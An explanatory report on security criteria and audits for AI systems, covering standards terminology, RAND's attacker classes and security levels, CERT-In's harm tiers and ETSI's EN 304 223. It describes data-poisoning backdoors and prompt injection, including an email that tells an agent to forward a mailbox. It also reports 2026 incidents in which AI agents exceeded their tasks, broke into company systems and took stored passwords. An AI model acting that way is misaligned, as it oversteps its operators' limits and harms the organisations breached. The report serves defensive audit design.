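# Security audits and encryption for AI systems: what international criteria would need to cover

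## What do standards, audits and assurance mean for an AI system?

Security assurance for an AI system means confidence, based on evidence, that safeguards protect the system against theft, tampering and disruption. The criteria are written requirements for what the safeguards must achieve. In an audit, someone examines the system against these criteria and reports how far it meets them. This approach developed around manufactured goods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define its terms in a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17000, which the Slovenian standards institute (SIST) reissued as *Conformity assessment* (2020).

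Many of the terms used in standards, audits and assurance have narrower meanings there than in conversation. A company can truthfully say that it follows published guidance, tests its systems and employs outside auditors, even if nobody independent of it has ever judged its security.

### The parts of an AI system

A learning algorithm uses training data, which may be text, images or records, to set a model's numerical parameters, which engineers usually call weights. The weights hold everything the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable machines without the developer's rules or monitoring. The training data can also be sensitive, for instance when it includes medical records or a customer's internal documents.

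An AI system includes code as well as weights. Some of the code trained the model, and some loads the finished weights and computes answers, a step known as inference. An intruder who can alter that code may not need to touch the weights. A prompt is the input that directs the model's response. The company that deploys the model often adds a system prompt, standing instructions that set the model's tone and rules before the user types anything.

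Users and other programs reach the model through a serving interface, commonly an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software communicate with another. Many systems also connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a company database. An attacker who manipulates such a model can also misuse whatever access those connections give it. The hardware is mainly specialised chips in data centres, and the developer may rent it from another firm.

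The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) defines several of these terms in its 2025 European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223). The standard requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets that records how the assets depend on one another. Recording the dependencies is harder than listing the assets. Physical security at a data centre does not protect against the risks of an API that responds to too many queries.

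### What "secure" can mean

Information security has three traditional aims. US federal law defines them, and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, repeats the definitions in its glossary. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see or receive information. A thief who copies a developer's model weights breaches it. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. An attacker can breach it through data poisoning, which means slipping malicious examples into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Availability means timely and reliable access to information. An attacker breaches it by flooding a hospital's chatbot with requests until it stops answering patients.

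These definitions need to be somewhat broader for AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST taxonomy of attacks, sorts attackers' goals under availability, integrity and privacy, according to a summary by OECD analysts. In a slide presentation, Vassilev described an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output, which covers more than altering a file. In an evasion attack, for example, the attacker changes only the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. An attacker can also breach confidentiality without taking a file, by sending a model many queries and using the answers to build an approximate copy, which is known as model extraction. An assessor who looked only for stolen or altered files would miss both attacks.

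Encryption and access control are two kinds of safeguard that come up constantly. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, a secret piece of data, can read it. Access control denies unauthorised access and permits authorised access. The definition collected by InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, includes management procedures as well as hardware and software. The two safeguards depend on each other. Encryption reduces the problem of guarding an enormous file to guarding a short key, and access control determines which people and programs may use that key. A thief who takes encrypted weights without the key gains very little, but an employee with permission to use the key can read the weights even if the stored copy is encrypted. A control is any single safeguard of this kind that an organisation can implement and an auditor can check.

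### Guidance, standards, contracts and law

Guidance is advice. A reader may follow all of it or none, and often nobody could say for certain which had happened, because the text contains nothing definite enough to fail. A well-known case from outside computing is ISO 26000, on social responsibility. As ANSI's *It's crystal clear* (2010) explained, that document deliberately contains no requirements against which anyone could audit or certify an organisation, even though ISO published it and it has a number like any other standard. (ANSI is the American National Standards Institute.)

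A standard in the fuller sense contains requirements, but it does not by itself oblige anyone to meet them. Under the ISO/IEC drafting rules (2021), an obligation arises only from something else, such as legislation or a contract that refers to the standard. A contract binds the parties who sign it, while legislation binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed. A bank could, for example, make conformance to a security standard a condition of buying access to a model.

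The same text can move from one of these categories to another. The UK government issued a voluntary code of practice for AI security and offered it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and the European Standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European Standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards, but this deadline created no duty for companies that build or use AI.

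The verb in a standard's provision shows whether it is a requirement or a recommendation. "Shall" marks a requirement, which under the ISO/IEC rules has to be objectively verifiable, and anyone who departs from it can no longer claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters think particularly suitable without ruling out others. Drafters avoid "must", which ISO and IEC reserve for constraints from outside the document, such as a national law or a law of nature. ETSI's *Requirements* also bars ETSI technical reports and guides from using "shall", so a reader can tell from the type of document whether it could contain requirements.

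ETSI's AI standard uses both *shall* and *should*. Developers *shall* release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others, so a developer that withholds them fails the standard. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and a recipient can recompute it to detect tampering. Developers and operators *should* use independent security testers with relevant skills, so a developer whose own staff do all the testing can still claim to conform.

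Four groups of standards bodies appear repeatedly in this field:

- ISO and IEC write standards for worldwide use, through technical committees drawn from their national members.
- CEN and CENELEC are the European standards committees for general and electrotechnical subjects; their members, from 34 countries in 2020, must adopt each European Standard as a national one.
- ETSI writes European standards for telecommunications and digital technology, and has a technical committee for securing AI.
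- NIST, a US government agency, publishes voluntary guidance and shared terminology on attacks against AI.

### Tests, audits, certificates and accreditation

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether someone or something meets stated requirements. According to ISO's *Conformity assessment* page, these requirements may come from a standard, a regulation or a contract.

A test follows a set procedure to determine one or more characteristics of a system. An engineer might log in with an ordinary employee's account, try to download the weights and record what happens. The result applies to that account on that day. An audit is wider. The auditor gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the subject meets the requirements. Under ISO/IEC 17000, the requirements have to exist before the audit starts, because without them the auditor could not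 know what information to collect.

Certification, which follows the examination, is an independent body's written assurance that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO does not certify anyone, so "certified by ISO" is always wrong; outside certification bodies do this using ISO's standards. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent and operates according to international standards. An accreditor therefore assesses the certifier, not the AI developer. ISO does not require accreditation, and a certifier without it may still be reputable. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced two older bodies on 1 January 2026 as the single international authority on accreditation, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) page of that name.

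"Attestation" has two meanings. In ISO/IEC 17000, it means issuing a statement that requirements have been met. Computer engineers use it for signed evidence from hardware about which software it is running and in what state. In AI security, it usually has the second meaning.

The remaining distinction is who carries out the assessment. An assessment is first-party when it is done by the developer or another provider of the thing being assessed. It is second-party when the assessor has a user's interest in the result, as a customer does before signing a contract. It is third-party when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the result. Because the labels depend on control and interest, SIST's text treats an internal audit by an outside consultant as first-party if the organisation controls the consultant's work. The same text lists consumer groups, and regulators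 that apply product law on consumers' behalf, as examples of second parties.

### One claim, followed through

Suppose a developer announces, "Our model weights are secure." As it stands, nobody can show the sentence to be false.

A security audit of an AI system first lacks a criterion. The criterion would need to specify which attackers the system must withstand, such as a curious employee, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. It would also need to specify which copies of the weights it covers, since the developer may have them on its training machines, on the servers that answer customers, in backups and at a cloud provider. A requirement can be worded as mandatory and still leave all this open. ETSI provides that where weights could be confidential, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place", but two competent auditors could disagree about what is proportionate.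 The ISO/IEC drafting rules, which do not govern ETSI, forbid phrases such as "sufficiently strong" for this reason.

Making a requirement more precise means choosing whether it specifies design or performance. The same rules illustrate the difference with a table. A design requirement would be that the table has four wooden legs, and a performance requirement would be that it passes a specified test of stability and strength. ISO and IEC prefer performance requirements wherever possible because they leave the maker free to find better designs, though they accept that testing can be complicated, costly and lengthy. For model weights, a design requirement might be that the developer shall encrypt every stored copy. An auditor can check that in an afternoon, but a firm that leaves the key next to the file will pass. A performance requirement might be that a skilled team with a given budget,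 starting from an ordinary employee's account, shall fail to extract the weights within a month. This is much closer to what people want to know, but testing it takes a skilled team up to a month. Workable criteria will probably need both kinds of requirement.

Once a criterion is set, evidence can show whether it has been met. For the encryption requirement, the evidence could be a list of every copy and the settings on each storage system; for the extraction requirement, it could be the team's record of what it tried. ISO/IEC 17000 distinguishes verification, which confirms that claims about past events or existing results are true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. The claim that nobody exported the weights last year could therefore be verified if the logs are complete, but the claim that nobody will steal them could at most be found plausible.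 The drafting rules are similarly strict about long-term claims. A standard may not specify a product's reliability or lifetime unless a known test can verify the claim in a reasonably short time, and a manufacturer's guarantee is not a substitute for that test.

Somebody then has to judge the evidence. If the developer judges it and publishes the result, ISO/IEC 17000 calls this a declaration. A declaration may be honest, but readers have to trust the party with the most to lose from a bad result. An independent body can instead issue a certificate, which covers only what is in its scope. A certificate for a data centre, for example, does not cover model weights stored in a partner's cloud account. ISO/IEC 17000 defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, but it does not specify how much of an auditor's income can come from one client before that client has effective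 control.

Even a sound certificate may have no effect when the developer breaks its terms. Under ISO/IEC 17000, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or other legal guarantee. ISO says that anyone who suspects a certificate is undeserved should first complain to the body that issued it. ISO offers to help the parties talk but does not promise a resolution. Consequences have to come from a customer who can cancel the contract, a certifier who withdraws the certificate, or a regulator with the power to fine. Without one of these, a developer can fail the audit and still claim that its weights are secure.

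No agreed international set of criteria for AI security exists as of December 2026. Some general standards apply internationally, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on managing information security in any kind of organisation, but no comparable standard settles what an AI developer has to protect, against whom, and how an outsider would check. The missing arrangement is what ISO/IEC 17000 calls a conformity assessment scheme, which identifies what is being assessed, the requirements and the method, and can operate internationally. Parts of such a scheme exist. ETSI has published security requirements and a separate specification, TS 104 216, for evaluating systems against them, and NIST has published a taxonomy of attacks. In *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos gave worked examples of how to meet each provision of the UK code but deliberately left out how to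 verify conformity, because standards bodies have their own process for that, which involves certifiers. Beyond what local law requires, a developer that calls its weights secure can still choose which document, if any, it is assessed against.

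## What can be attacked, and how much protection does each attacker call for?

An attacker can damage an AI system during training, while it is answering questions or while its weights are stored on a disk. The methods differ so much that a defence against one may do nothing against another. Security criteria therefore have to specify which attacks they cover and how much protection is enough. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, grades protection by the strongest attacker it should stop. In November 2026, CERT-In, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team, instead graded AI systems by the harm they could do.

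### Poisoned data and poisoned models

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data a model will be trained on, for instance by altering web pages or a shared dataset that the developer will collect. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, someone could add records to a bank's training data that label every payment with a certain reference code "legitimate". The finished fraud detector would then approve any payment with that code. It would still catch ordinary fraud, so it would pass its tests unless the testers happened to guess the code.

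The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2026) warned that a trigger could be a phrase, a pattern or invisible code in an outside document. US federal agencies process many public submissions and contractor documents, any of which could contain a trigger.

In model poisoning, the attacker alters the weights or the training code rather than the data, or publishes a tampered model for others to download. The last route is attractive because, according to the *SAFEAI Full Report* from the US non-profit MITRE, the high cost of training means that most organisations will acquire models from someone else, with little or no way to determine the risk of running them. The hashes that ETSI requires developers to release help only partly. A matching hash confirms that the customer received the file the supplier published, but that file may already have contained a backdoor.

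### Attacks through questions and answers

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input and can work by trial and error. A fraudster might split a transfer into smaller sums or reword its description, then keep adjusting and resubmitting it until the detector stops flagging it.

Confidentiality attacks use a model's answers to obtain information that should stay secret. In model extraction, the attacker trains a second model on the recorded answers and avoids much of the cost of developing the original. Other attacks recover training data. Models sometimes memorise rare passages, so an attacker who types the beginning of a customer record may get the model to complete it. Membership inference tests only whether a given record was in the training data, usually from how confidently the model handles it. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with one disease, confirming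 that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

A language model receives the operator's instructions and the material it is supposed to work on as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides an instruction in that material. For example, an email the model is asked to summarize might contain an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. The attacker needs no password and may never connect to the system. The damage depends mostly on the tools the model can use, since a chatbot without tools can only give a bad answer.

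### Ordinary theft of the weights

Stealing the weights gives an attacker the model itself, without the limits of extraction. RAND used rough prices to show why this is attractive. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments a language model processes). To run the stolen model, a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, and may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

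Most ways of reaching the weights are familiar from other industries. An intruder may exploit software that nobody has updated, trick an employee into giving up a password, find a forgotten copy on a less secure machine or bribe someone with access. RAND mentioned a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. It also counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time: a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Once copies circulate, a developer cannot recall them or add safeguards to them.

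### Incidents in 2026

More recent incidents have centred on agents, AI systems that use tools and carry out tasks with little supervision. FDD reported that in February 2026 the security firm Koi.ai found 824 malicious "skills" on ClawHub, an open marketplace where people download skills to give agents new abilities. That figure doesn't measure how many people installed them or what they lost, but it shows that an attacker can reach many agents by tampering with a shared component, without breaking into any AI company.

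The losses are clearer in cases that CERT-In disclosed in an advisory on 15 October 2026. AI agents under evaluation had gone beyond their assigned tasks and entered Indian computer systems. According to The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents*, one agent doing research with information from an American company reached sensitive information at an IT services firm in Noida that had previously worked for that company. In another case, agents obtained important passwords that an Indian enterprise had stored in plain text. A senior official told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed the models.

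According to The Quint's *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth*, none of the victims noticed that AI agents had broken into their systems, and the model providers disclosed the intrusions themselves. The agents used exposed credentials and cloud accounts with excessive permissions, weaknesses that a conventional security review should catch. The intrusions were unusual because no hacker had told the agents to break in.

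The next day, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) defined such an event as a control incident, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or safeguards. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explained that the system is the source of a control incident, whereas it is the target of an ordinary cyber incident. The agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection or a planted backdoor as instructed, since an adversary supplied the instruction. The same unauthorised payment could therefore belong to different categories depending on its cause, and investigators would have to find that cause before they knew which safeguard had failed.

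### RAND's five classes of attacker

To build its scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security companies and AI developers. It defined five classes of attacker by "operational capacity" (OC), then assigned one Security Level (SL) to each.

The definitions of the classes rest on the effort behind a single operation:

| Attacker class | Comparable effort | Examples | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
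| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied expertise, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
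| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise most | SL5 |

The researchers then compiled 38 attack vectors, or methods that help an attacker reach and copy the weights. These fall into nine categories, such as stolen credentials, supply chain attacks, physical break-ins and human intelligence. Five of the 38 vectors are specific to AI, including model extraction and prompts that cause a system to run an attacker's code.

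The experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming that the victim was an average technology company with widely available defences. For example, RAND's press release for the study (2024) said that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a vulnerability in the victim's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. Each defence against a vector is introduced at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. Eight vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals can leave them out.

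The scores apply to one operation, but an attacker who tries repeatedly is more likely to succeed at least once. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a defence stopped 98% of them and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. "Can likely thwart", the phrase in the definitions of SL1 to SL4, is therefore a weaker standard than it sounds. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, because it requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would thwart most top-priority operations.

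Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL1 an organisation encrypts the weights as best it can, restricts access and relies on standard commercial products. At SL2 it keeps weights off local devices, stores the encryption keys in a key management system and undergoes outside reviews. SL3 is the first level designed to counter insiders. Authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an elite outside team with access to the design and code tries to get past the defences. At SL4 the organisation no longer relies on software alone at critical points and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the weight store. SL5 puts the weights, except those in production use, on a completely isolated network. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

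An organisation cannot reach a security level by offsetting weak protection in one area with strong protection in another. If its network security is excellent but a backup is unguarded, a thief will take the backup. An audit score that adds up points across categories could therefore hide the gap an attacker would use.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. They disagreed about fundamentals at the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer had to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The upper levels therefore rest on informed judgement, and no one has validated them against a record of successful and failed attacks. RAND described the levels as neither a complete standard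 nor a compliance regime.

### From levels to controls

Two later projects have turned parts of the scale into something closer to a standard. Both start from NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that high-security organisations already use. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (25 August 2026) adapts 262 controls from the catalogue to address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible for organised criminals and insiders. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. The 2024 list has a similar number of vectors, 30, when the eight reserved for states are excluded.

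The form of the controls matters more than their number. The 2024 benchmark for SL3 contains entries such as "insider threat program", which two companies could implement very differently. Each control in the NIST catalogue is an instruction with blanks. For example, one requires organisations to enforce dual authorisation, so that two people must approve an action, and has a blank for the actions covered.

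*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) fills in some of these blanks for the highest level. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. For dual authorisation, it requires at least one approver of any operation on the weights to be from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Where the draft gives no value, each organisation still chooses its own, so the same requirement could be strict at one company and lax at another.

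The draft covers only the work that takes longest, mainly buildings, hardware and personnel vetting. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A company cannot meet that schedule if it starts building the facility after the decision. Nor can a chip maker add a security feature to a finished design in that time, because such features take years to develop.

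In the proposed design, training and internal use of the model take place on a network with no outside connection. Inside it are smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single facility, where only tested and signed code may run. People enter the protected areas through interlocking doors, and two authorised staff must be present at all times. A physical limit on the data rate out of each enclave is meant to prevent theft even if other measures fail. At one megabyte per second, for example, a thief would need about 11.6 days to copy a one-terabyte model. Staff would move larger amounts of data on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, and they do not know whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help.

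In 2024 RAND said that no one could yet achieve SL5. A later RAND report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026), suggests that SL5 is easier to achieve when the facility does less. It proposes SL5 facilities that only run finished models, and says that developers could build them now with proven technology. These facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those limits may suit an emergency service or a national security agency, but would hardly suit a laboratory that changes its code every day.

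### When the secret is an idea

A developer whose weights are secure can still lose its advantage if someone steals its algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build, such as a new training method. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reported that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which is a reduction by a factor of roughly 2.8 each year. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one model, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.

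The same limit on data rates that protects a terabyte of weights is useless here, because an employee can describe some insights in a few sentences at a party. With the help of 20 experts, the researchers identified 44 attack vectors, most of them carried over from the work on weights. Six are new:

- drawing insights out of employees in conversation
- former employees who take knowledge with them
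- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives insights away

The experts considered human intelligence the most serious category. They also judged that even the weakest attackers could use several vectors, including exposed credentials and social engineering, because these depend mainly on the defender's mistakes.

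Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes but defined a separate set of levels for insights. Higher levels rely more on compartmentalisation, so that few people know the whole of any method. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. A claim to be "at SL4" is therefore incomplete unless the company also names the asset.

### CERT-In's scale of harm

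CERT-In's *AI Security Auditing Guidelines*, published on 4 November 2026, start from the consequences of a failure. An organisation scores each AI system from one to four on eight risk factors. According to The Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), these include the severity of possible harm, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, the scale of impact, exposure, reversibility and how easy the system is to assess. The composite score places the system in a Low, Moderate, High or Critical tier, which determines how thorough the audit should be, from a self-assessment at the lowest tier to continuous monitoring at the highest.

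The scores measure inherent risk, the risk before counting any safeguards. An organisation cannot move a dangerous system into a lower tier by pointing to its firewall, and missing information does not justify a low score. Excluding safeguards is sensible because the point of the audit is to find out whether they work. If claimed safeguards lowered the score, an organisation could get a lighter audit by making bolder claims about them.

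Some characteristics, called escalation triggers, raise a system's tier whatever its composite score, so that a dangerous feature isn't averaged out. They include privileged access to production environments (the live systems a business runs on) and the lack of a reliable way to stop a system, roll it back or put it into a safe state. CERT-In also prescribes extra checks for agents, covering prompt injection and tool misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework*.

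The weak point is that organisations rate their own risk. An auditor has to validate the rating, and if the auditor's rating is higher, it prevails. But as The Quint pointed out, a system that its owner has rated Low may never come before an outside auditor. An understated rating may therefore go uncorrected. The Quint suggested that CERT-In publish examples for each sector and check a sample of the low ratings.

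### A bank's agent on both scales

A bank might use an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and corrects errors in payment records. The agent would have write access to production systems, so its corrections would take effect immediately, without a person approving each one.

To apply RAND's scale, the bank first has to establish where the weights are. If it uses a commercial model through an API, the vendor holds the weights and must protect them. If it runs an openly published model, the scale does not apply, because RAND sees no value in guarding copies of weights that anyone can download. The bank needs a security level only if it hosts a proprietary model on its own machines. Criminals and dishonest employees are obvious concerns for a bank, which points to SL3. A bank that expected foreign intelligence services to target the model would need SL4 or higher.

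The agent can make the same false payment in all three cases. An attacker could send an email with a hidden instruction to change the account number on a pending transfer, and the weights would remain safe. RAND's list includes prompts that trigger code execution, because these could help a thief reach the weights, but it leaves out other prompt injection.

The location of the weights matters much less on CERT-In's scale. An assessor might give the agent a four for seriousness of possible harm and data sensitivity, and a three for autonomy, exposure to outside emails and reversibility, since the bank can reverse some payments but not all. Another assessor might differ by a point on several of these, but this would have limited effect because write access to production systems would probably count as privileged access and trigger a higher tier. If the bank also had no tested way to stop the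 agent and undo its changes, a second trigger would apply. The agent would likely be rated High or Critical.

The bank now knows that it needs a demanding audit, but the tier doesn't specify which attackers the defences have to stop. A tester could imitate one hacker with $10,000 and a few weeks, or a ten-person gang with $1 million and several months, and call either one a test of a Critical system. An agent that resisted every attempt in the first test might still let the testers empty an account in the second.

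### Do international criteria need both?

CERT-In's tiers describe how much protection a system needs, while RAND's levels describe how strong its protection is. RAND says explicitly that its levels do not determine what security outcome anyone should require, so a developer can correctly describe itself as SL2 while holding a model that ought to be at SL4. International criteria could use CERT-In's tiers to set how much protection is required, and RAND's attacker classes to set the budget and time limit for the auditor's test.

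A harm scale could be enough if each grade comes with its own list of controls, but it is less helpful for performance requirements, where the auditor has to know how hard to try to break a defence before concluding that it holds. US federal practice uses lists of controls. The FIPS 199 standard grades a system's potential impact as low, moderate or high, and the grade selects a baseline from the NIST catalogue of controls. This arrangement is simple, and an auditor can check whether the organisation has installed each control. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), part of a project to adapt the catalogue to AI, assumes a moderate grade and the matching baseline before it adds any controls specific to AI.

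FIPS 199 grades the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability separately, an approach both RAND and CERT-In could use. RAND excluded integrity and availability from its study, and at SL5 it advises organisations to put security well ahead of availability, even when a critical production system needs repair. That is reasonable for a laboratory guarding its weights, but a bank's security is supposed to prevent harms such as a two-day halt in payments. A single level for the whole system would therefore be a poor guide for the bank.

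Tampering has begun to receive more attention. Thiergart and colleagues name all three aims as objectives of their draft, though their summary of the design lists no measure aimed chiefly at keeping a service running. To guard against tampering, they would hold outside data in a separate staging area until it passed automated screening and, where necessary, human review. They admit that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and would return to a clean one after discovering an attack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that existing standards do not sufficiently cover the integrity of those checkpoints or access to them.

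RAND's attacker classes could be extended to these other harms fairly easily, because they describe the attacker's people, time and money rather than the target. In the work on algorithmic insights, researchers kept the classes and asked experts to score the attacks again for a new asset. Experts would have to do the same for poisoning, prompt injection and outages. The scores would probably differ a good deal from those for theft, because sending a malicious email to an agent takes far fewer resources than smuggling out a terabyte of data.

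Neither scale fully covers the October incidents, in which the intruder was an AI agent. Such an agent has no budget or team in RAND's sense, but it may already hold valid credentials, so the nearest match is an insider. Thiergart and colleagues treat misbehaving models as a form of insider threat but leave the specific defences for later versions. CERT-In's factors cover part of the problem by including autonomy and the ability to stop the system. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked threat modelling for AI systems that attack their own infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective priorities. Several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services. They disclosed this conflict of interest, and independent reviewers examined it.

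AI also affects what attackers in each of the human classes can do. CERT-In has warned that criminals increasingly use AI tools to find vulnerabilities, and $1,000 may now buy an attack that required a larger team when the experts gave their scores in 2024. Criteria that refer to OC3 would need a date and a schedule for revising the feasibility scores. Otherwise, an old certificate will gradually represent less protection than it did when the auditor signed it.

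For the bank, a usable requirement could combine both approaches. The harm scale would put the agent in the High or Critical tier, and the criteria would require systems in that tier to withstand OC3 attackers. The auditor could then test whether ten experienced professionals with $1 million and several months, or one dishonest employee, can make the agent change a payment without authorisation. A separate requirement would set how quickly the bank must be able to stop the agent and restore the correct records, whether an attacker or the agent itself caused the problem.

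## What do published AI security standards require?

The bank in the last example needed a requirement that specifies an attacker and limits recovery time. EN 304 223, ETSI's European Standard for AI security, does neither. It requires the bank to analyse threats, give the agent only the permissions it needs and test a recovery plan, but lets the bank decide how much of each is enough. Other texts are stricter on particular points. A newer ETSI specification covers the machines that run AI, a draft European standard goes further on testing, and some general security catalogues are clearer about encryption.

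### The 13 principles of EN 304 223

The standard follows an AI system through five phases, from design to disposal:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks<br>2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance<br>3. Evaluate threats and manage risks<br>4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets<br>6. Secure the infrastructure<br>7. Secure the supply chain<br>8. Document data, models and prompts<br>9. Test and evaluate |
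| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations<br>12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

Most of the principles apply to developers, who create or adapt a model, and to system operators, who deploy it. Some also apply to data custodians, who control the data's permissions and integrity. One company can have several of these roles. The bank would be a system operator if it used a vendor's model unchanged, and also a developer if it adapted the model to its own records.

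When ETSI (2025) published the earlier technical specification, it counted 72 trackable principles under the 13 headings. The European Standard also has 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain at least one "shall", which marks a requirement, and 23 contain only "should", which marks a recommendation. All six provisions on the supply chain contain a requirement, compared with only two of the six on testing and one of the four on monitoring. This count shows where ETSI set requirements, but it indicates little about how secure a conforming system would be, because a provision about a staff newsletter counts as much as one about protecting model weights.

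Even a mandatory provision ("shall") may leave the important part as a recommendation ("should"). Developers and operators must analyse threats to their systems, but covering data poisoning, membership inference and similar attacks in their threat modelling is only recommended. Operators must log system and user actions, but analysing the logs for signs of a breach is only recommended, so a bank could keep complete logs that nobody reads and still conform.

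### Which of these could a company fail?

Some requirements are specific enough for an auditor to identify a clear failure. Training data from non-public sources may be present only in the training and development environments. If the auditor finds customer records from the training set on a production server, the developer has failed this requirement. Developers and operators must also publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

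Other requirements leave the result open. One calls for "proportionate protections" for confidential weights but doesn't say how to judge what is proportionate. Another says developers and operators must evaluate their existing access controls and identify appropriate measures. Read literally, it doesn't require them to implement those measures, though an auditor would probably expect them to. System operators also choose controls based partly on cost and their own risk tolerance, so two banks with the same agent and the same threats could install different safeguards and both conform.

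One ETSI provision requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are designed to withstand adversarial attacks, but it sets no limit on the attacker's skill or resources. Nobody could meet this requirement as written, and ETSI accepts in another provision that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems after an organisation has applied controls. An auditor therefore has to decide how skilled and well resourced an attacker the system must withstand.

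The provision on permissions is the most useful one for the bank's agent. An AI system's permissions in other systems have to be risk assessed and limited to what its function requires. This would prevent the bank from giving a customer-service agent access to the payroll. But correcting payment records is part of this agent's function, so it can keep its write access to them. The bank also has to create, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan. The ability to restore a known good state is only recommended, and recovery has no deadline.

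### No mention of encryption

No provision of EN 304 223 mentions encryption or key management. The only cryptographic technique in the requirements is hashing, which does not hide a file's contents. A developer could store its weights unencrypted in a guarded data centre, with few authorised staff, and argue that this is proportionate, while another developer might consider encryption the minimum.

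A baseline can reasonably omit encryption, because encrypting weights that anyone can download would be pointless and a rule that names a particular technique may become outdated. ETSI puts implementation examples in a separate guide, TR 104 128, which it can revise without changing the requirements. But if a requirement specifies neither encryption nor the result encryption should achieve, an auditor has no design to check or performance to test.

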